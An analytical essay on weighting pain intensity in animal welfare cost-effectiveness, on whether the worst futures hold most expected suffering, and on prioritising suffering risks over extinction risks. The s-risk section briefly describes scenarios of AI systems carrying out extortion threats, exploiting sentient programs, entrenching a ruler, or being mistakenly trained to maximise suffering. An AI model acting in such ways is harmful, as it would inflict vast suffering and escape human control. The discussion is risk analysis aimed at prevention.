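| Annoying | Unaffected | Most of the time | Drugs have no expected effect |
| Hurtful | Continues, but less often or less well | For a while, if distracted | Usual drugs at usual doses |
| Disabling | Mostly gives way to the pain; no enjoyment expected | Very briefly | Higher doses or stronger drugs |
| Excruciating | Stops completely | No | Perhaps only anaesthesia or unconsciousness |

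Excruciating pain, such as the pain of scalding, is normally intolerable even for a few seconds. An animal may run into danger to escape it, and many people would rather die than endure it.

These criteria rank pains but don't establish how much worse one is than another. The top class also has no upper limit, so it could include pains of very different intensity.

Researchers estimate how long an average animal spends in each class of pain because of a given problem, allowing for how common the problem is. They then add up the time within each class. For chickens bred for meat, the Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that lameness causes an average of 224 hours of hurtful pain and 54 hours of disabling pain, but no excruciating pain.

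### Why the institute keeps four totals

Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't combine the four totals into one because they have no good evidence for how to weight the classes against each other. They consider the weights far more uncertain than how common a pain is or how long it lasts, and think the weights may differ between species. An error in the weight for excruciating pain, the top class, would also affect the combined total more than anything else. If an animal spends ten minutes in each class, and excruciating pain is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain, the ten minutes of excruciating pain make up between 90% and 99.9% of the total.

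A single total also hides what happened to the animal, since months of aching and a few minutes of agony could produce the same figure. It requires assuming that enough mild suffering among many animals can equal extreme suffering in a few, which some people reject. The researchers had a tactical reason too. They feared that readers would focus on any weights they published, and that this would damage their credibility with academics and the industry.

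Many comparisons don't need weights. If we read the totals for the four classes separately, a reform that turns hurtful pain into annoying pain may look like a mixed result, because time in annoying pain increases. We can avoid this by counting the time in excruciating pain, in disabling pain or worse, in hurtful pain or worse, and in any pain. If a reform reduces all four counts, it is better under every set of weights that treats worse classes as worse. This is the dominance condition from happiness research, applied to hours instead of people.

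### Lameness against slaughter

The condition fails when one problem is brief and extreme and the other is longer and milder. Many chickens are stunned in electrified water before slaughter, and some electrical settings damage the carcass less but are worse at making birds unconscious. The institute estimates that with these settings the average bird spends 70 seconds in excruciating pain, 156 in disabling pain and 68 in hurtful pain.

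Let e be the badness of a second of excruciating pain and h that of a second of hurtful pain, with a second of disabling pain counting as 1. Subtracting the slaughter times from those for lameness, slaughter is worse when

70e > 192,912 + 805,396h, so e > 2,756 + 11,506h.

The institute gives a threshold of about 3,000 if we ignore hurtful pain and over 14,000 if we include it. The second figure requires h = 1, so the institute weighted hurtful pain the same as disabling pain there, although it declines to set weights.

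Others have committed themselves to a full set. Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes for donors, expressed a year in each class in DALYs. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project’s Humane Slaughter Initiative*, used multiples of the value of a very happy life, which he also treats as DALYs:

| | Annoying | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
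| Rethink Priorities | 0.01–0.02 | 0.1–0.25 | 2–10 | 60–150 |
| Grilo | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100,000 |

Under the first set of weights, excruciating pain is 240 to 1,500 times as bad as hurtful pain, so one minute of it equals 4 to 25 hours of hurtful pain. Under Grilo's weights, one minute of excruciating pain equals about 69 days of hurtful pain.

This difference reverses the ranking of the two chicken problems. With the values from Rethink Priorities' ranges that make slaughter look worst, lameness is still 43 times as bad as slaughter per bird, but with Grilo's weights, slaughter is 2.6 times as bad as lameness.

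Grilo's earlier weights gave a different ranking, with lameness 2.9 times as bad as slaughter. He originally put disabling pain at 100 and lowered it to 10 after reading studies of human pain, particularly the one by Wallenstein's group on cancer and postoperative patients. He left excruciating pain at 100,000, which raised its ratio to disabling pain from 1,000 to 10,000, although he learned nothing new about excruciating pain from the studies.

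### Shrimp against hens

Grilo was evaluating the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that supplies producers with electrical stunners so that shrimp don't suffocate or die in ice. He estimated that the programme averts the equivalent of 639 DALYs per dollar, 139 times as much as campaigns to free hens from cages. Nearly all of the benefit comes from averting about seven minutes of excruciating pain per shrimp.

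If we use the geometric mean of each of Rethink Priorities' ranges instead and keep his other inputs, the figure falls to about 0.7 DALYs per dollar. His estimate for cage-free campaigns, 4.59, would also fall, but probably by much less. It would be about 0.7 if all the benefit came from reducing hurtful pain and 2.1 if it all came from reducing disabling pain. Shrimp stunning would then be no more cost-effective than the hen campaigns, unless a good part of the hens' benefit also came from reducing excruciating pain.

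The weights also affect comparisons with humans. Grilo values saving a human life at 51 DALYs, which equals the benefit of stunning about 1,200 shrimp under his weights and about 1.1 million under Rethink Priorities'. MHR, a forum user who had analysed the same charity a year earlier, got a much lower estimate than Grilo and attributed the gap mainly to the weights. Following an earlier Rethink Priorities report, MHR had treated excruciating pain as 33 times as bad as hurtful pain. MHR now considers that ratio at least ten times too low, but is also sceptical of a ratio of 100,000.

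### What supports a weight of 100,000

Rethink Priorities compared the institute's descriptions of pain with descriptions of conditions in the Global Burden of Disease study. This is a reasonable way to set weights for annoying and hurtful pain, but the study's disability weights only go up to 1, so the figures of 2–10 and 60–150 must be extrapolations.

Grilo's weights are guesses about the trades he would make himself. At a weight of 100,000, 0.864 seconds of excruciating pain cancels out a day of very happy life. Intuitions about less than a second of pain are hard to interpret because pain takes time to build up and such a short burst would leave little memory. Suppose someone would accept 0.8 seconds of severe burning to keep a healthy day, but would give up the day to avoid 86 seconds of it. The first choice implies a weight below 108,000 and the second a weight above 1,000. Both choices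 seem sensible, and they are compatible with any weight in between.

He also appeals to what people do in extreme pain. On his weights, about 4.4 hours of excruciating pain cancel out 50 years of healthy life, yet he guesses that many people would take their own lives after a few seconds of it. If so, a weight of 100,000 may not be too high. But a person on fire isn't comparing the next minute with the next 50 years. William McAuliffe, who ran a workshop on measuring pain with Adam Shriver in 2023, raised this problem in the discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*. He suggests that beyond a certain severity, people may be unable to make themselves choose the more intense pain, even if it would end much sooner. Their refusal would then show a loss of control and not necessarily an enormous difference in intensity. Grilo also acknowledges that pain this severe often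 comes with injuries that leave a person little healthy life to lose.

Descriptions of torture are probably the most persuasive argument for giving excruciating pain a high weight. Schuck-Paim's examples of such pain are severe burns over large areas of the body, dismemberment and extreme torture. If excruciating pain were 600 times as bad as hurtful pain, and hurtful pain cancelled out an equal time of healthy life, then a healthy day with two minutes of torture would still be worth having. Grilo finds that absurd, and most people would probably agree. But torture and dismemberment also involve terror, mutilation and the prospect of death, and it is hard to imagine the pain without them.

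The larger problem is whether the animals feel anything comparable. Grilo's figure of seven minutes of torture-like pain in suffocating shrimp is an extrapolation, not an observation. He assumed that they spend up to 30 minutes in disabling pain, then added excruciating pain in the same proportion as in an estimate for shrimp killed in ice. With his weights, even a small chance that the pain is excruciating dominates the result. If a minute of pain has a 1% chance of being excruciating and a 99% chance of being disabling, the excruciating case supplies 99% of its expected badness. A weight based on the worst human experiences therefore makes the conclusion depend on a classification that is very hard to check in a shrimp.

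### Ten thousand dollars on twelve minutes

The human studies point to much lower ratios. Ambitious Impact, which helps to start new charities, uses them in a single index, described in its *SADs (Suffering-Adjusted Days)* (2024). One suffering-adjusted day is a day of disabling pain for one human. For animals, the main formula multiplies time in each class of pain by a weight for its severity, the probability that the species is sentient, and the species' estimated capacity for welfare.

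Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, used these weights for *Announcing ACE’s 2025 Charity Recommendations*. Six academic estimates, which together counted for 45%, put excruciating pain at about 7 times as bad as hurtful pain. Surveys of effective altruists and animal advocates counted for the other 55% and put it at about 62,800 times as bad. The overall ratio was about 1,000, which is what a weighted geometric mean gives. An ordinary weighted average would have given about 34,500, because the two sets of figures differ by a factor of nearly 9,000.

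Ambitious Impact's 2026 revision lowered the ratio to about 50. The researcher behind it, who posts as weeatquince, cites the study of women in labour, in which about a third of the 37 women chose two hours of pain at 9 over 18 hours at 1. That minority treated a 9 as less than nine times as bad as a 1, which is good evidence that people differ. The majority's answers set only a lower limit, because someone who considers a 9 ten times as bad as a 1 would make the same choice as someone who considers it ten thousand times as bad.

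Grilo objects that these women's worst pain was probably disabling, not excruciating. Weeatquince replies that analysts shouldn't assume, without evidence, that people underestimate the worst pain imaginable, but concedes that the revision may be wrong to treat hurtful pain as 4.8 on a 0–10 scale and excruciating pain as 10. The women were in pain for hours, whereas the institute's top class is pain that nobody would willingly tolerate for more than seconds. If these are different kinds of pain, a ratio of 50 could be right for severe labour but far too low for scalding.

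A ratio of 50 implies that 12 minutes of excruciating pain is as bad as 10 hours of hurtful pain. Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that more than two thirds of people would choose the 10 hours. Weeatquince was willing to risk only $100, which Grilo thought too little to be worth arranging. Weeatquince also expected the wording of the question to decide the winner. People might well answer differently if the survey mentioned torture than if it mentioned "9.5 out of 10". Using the institute's full definitions with concrete examples, as Grilo proposed, would at least ensure that everyone was judging the same pain. Asking people who have recently felt excruciating pain, such as cluster headache patients, would be better still.

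### Four totals or one index

Supporters of an index argue that funders use weights whether or not they write them down. weeatquince points out that choosing to work on overcrowding instead of slaughter already means choosing to reduce longer, less extreme pain. This is right about decisions, but researchers don't have to include weights in their measurements, and a study of how long chickens are lame will still be useful when opinions about torture have changed.

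Some summaries that seem neutral also contain weights. The talk *Quantifying animal suffering and the impact of interventions* combines disabling and excruciating pain into one figure for "intense pain". That figure is fine as one of several cumulative counts starting from the most intense grade. But a funder who ranks projects by it alone treats a second of being scalded the same as a second of severe lameness, which is even less plausible than a ratio of 50. Animal Charity Evaluators also considers the number of animals helped per dollar, which ignores intensity. Partly for that reason, it thinks different pain weights would not have changed its 2025 recommendations, although they would have favoured pigs and salmon over laying hens.

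Reports should therefore give the four totals first and show how any index is calculated from them. Ambitious Impact's revised model now gives both the totals and an index, and Animal Ask, another research group, lets users choose how much extra weight to give intense experiences. When one option is better at every step, counting down from the most intense grade, the weights can be left out. Otherwise, the most useful figure is often the weight at which the decision changes, because a funder may be confident that the right weight is above or below it without knowing the exact value.

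For lameness and slaughter, that figure is an excruciating-to-disabling ratio of about 3,900 if hurtful pain is a tenth as bad as disabling pain and both reforms cost the same per bird. Rethink Priorities' ratios run from 6 to 75, all far below the threshold, so anyone who accepts them can choose the lameness reform without settling on a number. But if fixing the stunning cost a hundredth as much per bird as the lameness reform, the threshold would fall to about 37, which is inside that range. A funder who accepted the range could no longer choose between the reforms without judging, at least implicitly, whether the true ratio is above or below 37.

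## Whether the worst futures hold most expected suffering

Someone who wants to reduce suffering in the distant future has to weigh problems that may never arise. The usual method is to calculate expected suffering by multiplying the suffering in each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. A future with a 1% chance and a thousand times as much suffering as each of the others contributes about ten times as much to that sum as all the others combined.

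Tobias Baumann, who researches s-risks, asks in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* how unevenly expected suffering is distributed across possible futures. If a few terrible futures hold most of it, it is worth studying those futures and how to prevent them. If it is spread widely, it is better to do things that help in many futures.

To make the question exact, Baumann ranks futures from worst to least bad. S_α is the amount that the worst fraction α of futures, measured by probability, contributes to expected suffering, so S₁ is the whole amount. His "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" is that S_α/S₁ is large even when α is small. For example, the worst 1% of futures might hold more than 50% of expected suffering, or the worst 5% more than 80%. He admits that these thresholds are arbitrary. He also suggests using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure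 income inequality:

G = (2/S₁) × ∫₀¹ S_α dα − 1.

G is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and close to 1 if a tiny fraction of futures contains nearly all of it. Baumann would count a value of 0.75 or more as dominance. For comparison, he puts the Gini coefficient of global income at 0.61 to 0.68.

### The share held by the worst 1%

Baumann thinks it plausible to model future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and what they value. Such a product tends towards a lognormal distribution, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy used for individual experiences. How unequally suffering is distributed across futures then depends only on σ, the standard deviation of its logarithm. Across the middle 95% of futures, the amount of suffering varies by a factor of about 50 at σ = 1, about 2,500 at σ = 2 and about 130,000 at σ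 = 3.

To find the share held by the worst 1%, write suffering as S = e^(μ + σZ), where Z follows a standard bell curve. The worst 1% of futures are those with Z above 2.326. Each future counts in proportion to e^(σZ), and

e^(σz) × e^(−z²/2) = e^(σ²/2) × e^(−(z − σ)²/2).

So weighting futures by their suffering moves the bell curve σ to the right and multiplies it by a constant, which cancels when we take a ratio. The share is the part of the shifted curve that lies beyond 2.326:

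S₀.₀₁/S₁ = Φ(σ − 2.326),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. For the worst 5%, 1.645 replaces 2.326. The Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function.

| σ | Held by worst 1% | Held by worst 5% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 26% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 37% | 64% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 75% | 91% | 0.97 |

The middle row closely resembles the distribution of wealth in the United States. Magnus Vinding, another s-risk researcher, reports in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* that in 2007 the richest 1% owned 35% of the wealth, the richest 5% owned 62%, and the bottom 60% owned less than 5%. A lognormal distribution with σ = 2 gives 37%, 64% and 4% for the same groups.

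Baumann's three criteria can disagree. The Gini coefficient reaches 0.75 at σ = 1.63, when the worst 1% of futures hold 24% of expected suffering, but they don't hold half until σ reaches 2.33. Distributions with the same Gini coefficient can also differ in how much suffering the worst futures hold. Under a Pareto distribution, the power law researchers often use for deaths in wars, a coefficient of 0.75 puts 52% of the total in the worst 1%. The shares are a more direct measure of whether the worst futures hold most expected suffering.

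Knowing whether a distribution is heavy-tailed also isn't enough to tell whether the worst futures hold most expected suffering. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Every lognormal distribution meets this definition, even one with σ = 0.3, where the worst 1% of futures hold about 2% of expected suffering. The distribution in the opening example doesn't meet it, because it has a maximum, yet a single future with a 1% chance holds 91% of expected suffering.

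### How far apart the futures are

Nobody has measured σ for the future, so Baumann reasons from other harms. The evidence that a few wars cause most war deaths is fairly strong. Damage from natural disasters also seems to have a heavy tail, though few people prepare for an earthquake that kills half the population. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their budget on the worst crimes. Fishing and insect farming could rival factory farming as present-day sources of suffering, even though factory farming may look dominant. He concludes that common sense favours a moderate focus on the worst cases.

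Baumann then considers whether future suffering is different. Most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, which leaves room for some to be vastly worse. Researchers have described ways this could happen, such as a powerful agent threatening to create suffering to extort something. Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out such threats on a large scale, and he isn't sure that the range of outcomes is wider than for wars. He recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

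One of his reasons is that expected suffering may not span more than about six orders of magnitude. But the share held by the worst futures depends on how many futures fall within that millionfold range. If 95% do, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1% hold 88% of expected suffering. If 99.9% do, σ is about 2.1 and the worst 1% hold 41%.

The figures also depend on the lognormal shape. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) also treats the value of the future as a product of factors, though its focus is how good the future could be. In its toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the top 1% of futures hold about 12% of the expected value, whereas they would hold 46% under a lognormal distribution with the same σ (about 2.2). The share is lower in the toy model because no factor can exceed 1, so the product can't have a long upper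 tail. If physical limits similarly cap the factors behind future suffering, the lognormal figures are too high.

Baumann also separates two meanings of "a future". We don't know how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation, and the answers could change the total amount of suffering enormously whatever anyone does. He therefore prefers to compare states of the world, described by things like who holds power and how advanced their technology is, using each state's expected suffering averaged over these cosmic unknowns. Suppose σ is 1.5 for differences between states and 3 for an independent cosmic factor. If we count every combination of state and cosmic factor as a separate future, σ is √(1.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.35 and the worst 1% hold 85% of expected suffering. If we average over the cosmic factor first, it multiplies every state's suffering by the same amount, and the worst 1% of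 states hold only 20%. Baumann's moderate conclusion applies to states averaged in this way. He thinks extremes are more likely to dominate when every combination counts as a separate future.

### Adding intensity to the model

Intensity is one of the factors in the product. If a future contains N suffering beings, each suffers for a time T and the average intensity is I, total suffering is N × T × I. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so if the three factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up:

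σ² = σ_N² + σ_T² + σ_I².

Suppose numbers and duration together have σ = 2. If σ_I is 0.3, average intensity differs by a factor of about 3 across the middle 95% of futures, and the worst 1% hold 38% of expected suffering. If σ_I is 1.5, average intensity differs by a factor of about 360, and the share rises to 57%, which is above Baumann's 50% threshold. Whether his hypothesis is true could therefore depend on which view of intensity is right.

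How much it matters depends on everything else in the product:

| σ for numbers and duration | Worst 1% hold, if σ_I = 0.3 | Worst 1% hold, if σ_I = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 38% | 57% |
| 4 | 95% | 97% |

Because the squares of the σs add, the largest σ dominates the sum. In the last row, the middle 95% of futures differ by a factor of about 6 million in numbers and duration, and the intensity scale hardly affects the result. That range isn't extreme. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system, and a galaxy full of suffering would be worse than a solar system full of suffering by a similar factor. So uncertainty about how many beings will exist can matter more than uncertainty about how steeply the pain scale rises.

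A moral weighting function enters the formula in the same place as felt intensity. For example, if badness rises with the square of average intensity, the logarithm doubles, and so does σ_I.

Assuming that intensity is independent of numbers and duration can matter as much as σ_I. A regime that inflicted suffering deliberately might make it both widespread and intense. If numbers and duration correlate with intensity at 0.5 on the log scale, the share rises from 57% to 76%. But the largest populations might consist of simple minds that suffer mildly, which would make the correlation negative. At −0.5, the share falls to 30%, lower than the 37% it would be if intensity didn't vary at all.

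### Extreme experiences and extreme futures

The factor I is an average over all the suffering in a future, so it can be nearly the same across futures even when experiences differ widely in intensity. Suppose every possible future contains the same very large number of hours of suffering, and each hour's intensity is drawn independently from the same lognormal distribution with σ = 2. The worst 1% of hours account for 37% of the suffering in each future. But average intensity is practically the same in every future, so the worst 1% of futures account for only about 1% of expected suffering.

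Suffering can also be concentrated in the worst futures without being concentrated in the worst hours. If every hour of suffering is equally intense but the number of hours varies between futures with σ = 2, the worst 1% of futures hold 37% of expected suffering, while the worst 1% of hours hold only 1%. Evidence for heavy-tailed valence therefore does not support Baumann's hypothesis.

The two claims can also lead to different priorities. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes "lexicality in expectation", the view that there is so much extreme suffering in expectation that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be worse. Someone who accepts this should try to prevent agony wherever it occurs, and much of it might occur in fairly ordinary futures.

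Intensity matters most to Baumann's question when the worst futures differ from the rest in the kind of suffering they contain. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a future with mild pain, and a 1% chance that the same number of beings spend the same time in agony. If agony is r times as bad as mild pain, the second future's share of expected suffering is

0.01r / (0.01r + 0.99).

That is 9% if r = 10 and 91% if r = 1,000.

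If we don't know r, we can't settle the question by averaging it, because the result depends on which pain we use as the unit. Suppose r is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. With mild pain as the unit, agony is worth 505 on average, and the agonising future holds 84% of expected suffering. With agony as the unit, mild pain is worth either a tenth or a thousandth, which averages 0.0505, and the agonising future holds only 17%. Philosophers call this a two-envelopes problem. Both averages are correct, but each holds the value of a different pain fixed. We would need a reason to choose one, and the evidence on pain ratings doesn't provide it.

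### Betting on one scenario

Vinding argues that even if the worst 1% of futures hold 57% of expected suffering, it doesn't follow that anyone who wants to reduce suffering should work on the single worst scenario, because the worst 1% can contain many different scenarios. Word frequencies, which are even more skewed than wealth, illustrate this. In the Brown Corpus, a large collection of American English text, "the" makes up about 7% of all words and "of" another 3.5%, and 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of the text. If sources of suffering followed the same pattern, anyone who wanted to address half of the suffering would still have 135 problems to work on.

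Suppose a narrow project reduces suffering in the worst 1% of futures by a proportion x, while a broad one reduces it in all futures by a proportion y. If the worst 1% contain 57% of expected suffering, the narrow project prevents more when 0.57x > y, so x must be more than about 1.8 times y. At the lower intensity spread, where the worst 1% contain 38%, x must be more than about 2.6 times y. But if the worst 1% consist of ten equally important scenarios and the narrow project addresses only one, x must be more than about 18 times y even with the 57% share. The number of distinct scenarios in the worst 1% can therefore affect the comparison more than their total share of expected suffering does.

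Vinding's main example of broad work is movement building, which means getting more people and money behind efforts to reduce suffering. This could help with many risks at once, take advantage of easy opportunities to reduce each one, and help people find out which are worst. He compares focusing on one risk to drawing one ticket from a hundred in the hope that it is the longest. A choice based on speculation will probably be wrong, and the worst source of suffering may be one that nobody has thought of. In a footnote crediting Vinding, Baumann accepts that robust strategies could be better than betting on a particular scenario even if extreme outcomes dominate.

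The worst futures may also be the hardest to influence. *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering* (Baumann, 2020) lists assumptions that, if true, would make our efforts matter more. One is that powerful actors will come into serious conflict and fail to compromise, which would mean there is more suffering to prevent. Another is that future society will allow compromise, which would give reformers more influence. The same plan can't be based on both assumptions. Baumann suggests letting such wagers shift priorities moderately, without treating the assumptions as more probable than they are.

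Vinding claims only that a broad strategy may prevent more suffering than a narrow one. He also argues that people should correct towards breadth because they tend to fix on their favourite hypothesis. That is reasonable, but it is hard to tell whether broad work, such as growing a movement, has made any future less terrible, whereas a specific safeguard can at least be tested. A narrow project is easiest to defend when several independent arguments point to the same scenario and there is a known way to prevent it.

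### When expected suffering has no finite value

All of these shares divide by total expected suffering, S₁, so they make sense only if S₁ is finite. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that the expected value of the future may not exist. He directs this argument at views that combine three claims: lives count equally whenever they occur, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in each life, and the best option has the highest expected value.

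He illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game, in which the nth outcome has probability 1/2ⁿ and a value of 2ⁿ/n, with alternating signs. Multiplying values by probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms sum to about 0.69 in this order. But rearranging them can produce any total, and the game doesn't specify an order, so it has no expected value even though every outcome is finite.

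Wilkinson describes a possible future that would behave much like the Pasadena game. Life spreads through space in clusters, which the expansion of the universe eventually isolates from one another. Each cluster may die out or found a new one. If founding is at least as likely as dying out, the total number of years that clusters exist has an extremely heavy tail. Wilkinson simplifies this to a distribution he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v eventually falls in proportion to |v|^(−3/2). The good futures contribute plus infinity to the average and the bad ones minus infinity, so the average is undefined. It remains undefined even if we give the model a probability of one in a billion, because a billionth of infinity is still infinite. We would have to rule the model out completely, and Wilkinson doubts that anyone knows enough physics to do that.

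If we count only suffering, we leave out the positive half, and the expected total is infinite. S₀.₀₁ is also infinite, so Baumann's ratio is infinity divided by infinity. A physical limit on suffering would make both finite, but the ratio would then depend on the limit. Suppose the chance that suffering exceeds x is 1/√x for any x above 1, up to a maximum M. Expected suffering is then 2√M − 1. If M is a million, the worst 1% of futures hold 95% of it. If M is 100 million, they hold 99.5%, and expected suffering is ten times as large. As M grows, any fixed fraction of the worst futures, however small, comes to hold nearly all expected suffering. The hypothesis is then true in its most extreme form, but it doesn't help us choose which scenarios to work on.

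The infinite tail comes from the number of beings and how long they survive. Even if we knew that the worst pain was only ten times as intense as the mildest, expected suffering would still be infinite.

One of the two solutions Wilkinson considers is sensitivity to risk, where each further unit of value counts for less as the total moves away from zero. For suffering, this means an additional victim matters less in a future that already has many, which some people will find hard to accept. The discount also has to be steep. Wilkinson's example of a square root isn't enough for the Aquila game, because the average of √|v| is still infinite, but a cube root would work.

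He prefers to extend expected value theory. His Invariant Value Theory leaves out equal slices of probability at the best and worst ends of the distribution, averages the rest, and takes the limit as the slices shrink to zero. For the symmetric Aquila game, the two sides cancel and the result is 0. With suffering alone, nothing cancels the tail, so the result is still infinite. But an extended version compares two options by matching the worst outcome of one with the worst of the other, and so on through the distribution. It can favour an option that reduces suffering at every point, even if both options have infinite totals.

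The extended theory also implies that any improvement in the odds of a good long-term future, however small, is better than any benefit to a finite number of people alive today. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this consequence. He concedes that his theory might fail under more complicated models of the future, which would revive the case for risk sensitivity.

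## Suffering risks against extinction risks

Most people who worry about the long-term dangers of AI want above all to prevent human extinction. A smaller group puts suffering risks (s-risks) first because they think a future full of suffering would be far worse than an empty one. The strength of their case depends partly on what counts as an s-risk.

Max Daniel defined s-risks in two ways in *S-risks* (2017), a talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in this field. Under the first definition, an s-risk is a risk of severe suffering across the cosmos, far more than has ever occurred on Earth. Under the second, the suffering has to be significant relative to expected future suffering.

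The looser phrase "astronomical suffering" covers very different futures. Suppose 10³⁰ people live happily across many galaxies, and one in 100 billion gets a headache each year. That makes 10¹⁹ headaches a year, more than a billion for every person alive today. Judged by total suffering, this near-utopia could belong in the same category as a universe in which everyone is tortured. If the definition requires severe suffering, it excludes the headaches but still includes a civilization of the same size in which one person in 100 billion is tortured. The relative definition can exclude both, but it makes the label depend on forecasts, so an event can stop being an s-risk because we become more pessimistic about everything else.

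*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk, a category that also includes extinction. Daniel does too, but he notes a possible exception, a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. If equal amounts of the two cancel out, the happiness outweighs the suffering by three to one. If suffering counts more than three times as much as happiness, an empty universe would be better.

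The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several ways AI could lead to an s-risk. AI systems with different goals might create suffering to carry out a threat, even if none of them wanted suffering for its own sake. An indifferent system might use sentient programs as workers or run simulations containing sentient beings. A sadistic or vengeful ruler could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Developers could also cause a "near miss", in which they teach an AI to care about suffering but mistakenly make it try to increase suffering instead of reducing it. OpenAI once had a harmless case of this kind of error, when a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people rated badly.

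### A factor of a thousand

Suppose a project removes a fraction t of a risk that has probability p. Let B be the badness of the worst future and L the value that extinction would destroy. With the subscripts s for s-risks and x for extinction, work on s-risks does more good when

p_s × t_s × B > p_x × t_x × L.

If s-risks are 100 times less likely than extinction, and the same money removes only a tenth as large a fraction of the risk, this becomes

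B / L > 100 × 10 = 1,000.

The worst future would have to be more than a thousand times as bad as losing a good future.

Both inputs are guesses. Daniel thinks s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, while the later guide says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. These claims are compatible, since Daniel's claim is about s-risks in general. But it would be a mistake to combine the probability of the whole category with the badness of its worst member. If one s-risk in a hundred has badness B and the rest are a thousandth as bad, the average s-risk is about 1% as bad as B.

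The factor of 10 for tractability could also be wrong in either direction. Few people work on s-risks, so easy opportunities may remain, and steering AI away from the worst outcomes may be easier than aligning it fully with human values. Daniel gives the example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would keep the suffering from lasting longer. If s-risks were as tractable as extinction, the threshold would fall to 100. However, work on s-risks can backfire. According to the guide, it is doubtful that alignment research reliably reduces s-risks, because it could make near misses more likely and give malevolent people control of a powerful technology.

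Recent plans at the Center on Long-Term Risk are largely about this part of the calculation. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) describes a "strategic readiness" agenda to work out when and how interventions reliably reduce s-risks. It also calls for closer ties with AI companies and government AI safety institutes, since many promising technical measures would depend on them. The *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the group's research as mainly about preventing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. The group was seeking $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, so this is still a small field.

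When B/L is uncertain, its estimated value depends on which future we use as the unit. Suppose the worst future is equally likely to be exactly as bad as the good one is good, or 10,000 times as bad. If we use the good future as the unit, the average ratio is about 5,000, which passes the threshold. If we use the worst future as the unit, the good one is worth either 1 or 0.0001, which averages about 0.5, so the ratio is only about 2. The choice of unit therefore determines which risk comes first. The same two-envelopes problem arises in comparing agony with mild pain.

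### Stretching both sides of the scale

The ratio B/L is the product of three factors:

- **Numbers:** hours of suffering in the worst future, divided by hours of happiness in the good one.
- **Intensity:** how strong the suffering is, compared with the happiness.
- **Moral weight:** how much an hour of suffering counts against an hour of equally intense happiness.

Ten times the hours, ten times the intensity and ten times the weight would be just enough to reach a combined factor of 1,000. If an AI used only a thousandth of its resources in ways that caused suffering, the factor for hours might be 1/1,000, and intensity and weight together would have to add a factor of a million to reach the same total.

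A heavy-tailed scale of pain does not by itself show that s-risks should take priority over extinction risks, because pleasure may be heavy-tailed too. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's hypothesis covers both, and their respondents gave the same median ratio of 2 for each. If both scales are heavy-tailed, that increases the value of a good future as well as the badness of a bad one.

To see how this works, suppose everyone in the good future has a happiness of 8 out of 10, and the same number of people in the bad one have a suffering of 8. As in the earlier pain example, let intensity at rating r be bʳ − 1. Raising b from 1.3 to 2 multiplies both stakes by about 36, but their ratio stays at 1. The scale affects the ratio only when the two futures are at different points on it, such as happiness at 6 and suffering at 9:

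| Factor per point (b) | Happiness 8, suffering 8 | Happiness 6, suffering 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 |

Even with a gap of three points, intensity alone reaches the threshold only if each point multiplies the feeling by ten.

Some s-risks could plausibly involve suffering more intense than the happiness in a good future. Someone who threatens to create suffering has a reason to make it as intense as possible, whereas people building a good society also want friendship, knowledge and art, and might not maximise pleasure. An AI that uses sentient programs as workers has no particular reason to put them in agony. The steepness of the pain scale therefore matters more for s-risks caused by threats or cruelty than for those caused by indifference.

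### Pleasure per joule

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that people should expect symmetry between the extremes of pleasure and pain. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* explains that he imagined matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which he called hedonium, and a counterpart for pain, which he called dolorium. His default expectation was that hedonium would produce as many units of pleasure per joule of energy as dolorium would produce units of pain.

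Evolution may explain why pain seems stronger than pleasure in humans. An animal loses far more chances to reproduce by dying than it gains from a single mating, so evolution would make a deadly injury feel worse than sex feels good. Engineers designing digital minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance.

If H = D and both futures use the same energy with perfect efficiency, the good one contains as much pleasure as the bad one contains pain. This holds however intense the individual experiences are, because more intense experiences leave energy for fewer minds. So we can't raise the intensity factor in B/L and assume that the number of minds stays the same. Real futures would probably be far less efficient. If a good one produced pleasure at 1% of the maximum rate and a bad one produced pain at 10%, the bad one would contain ten times as much pain as the good one contained pleasure.

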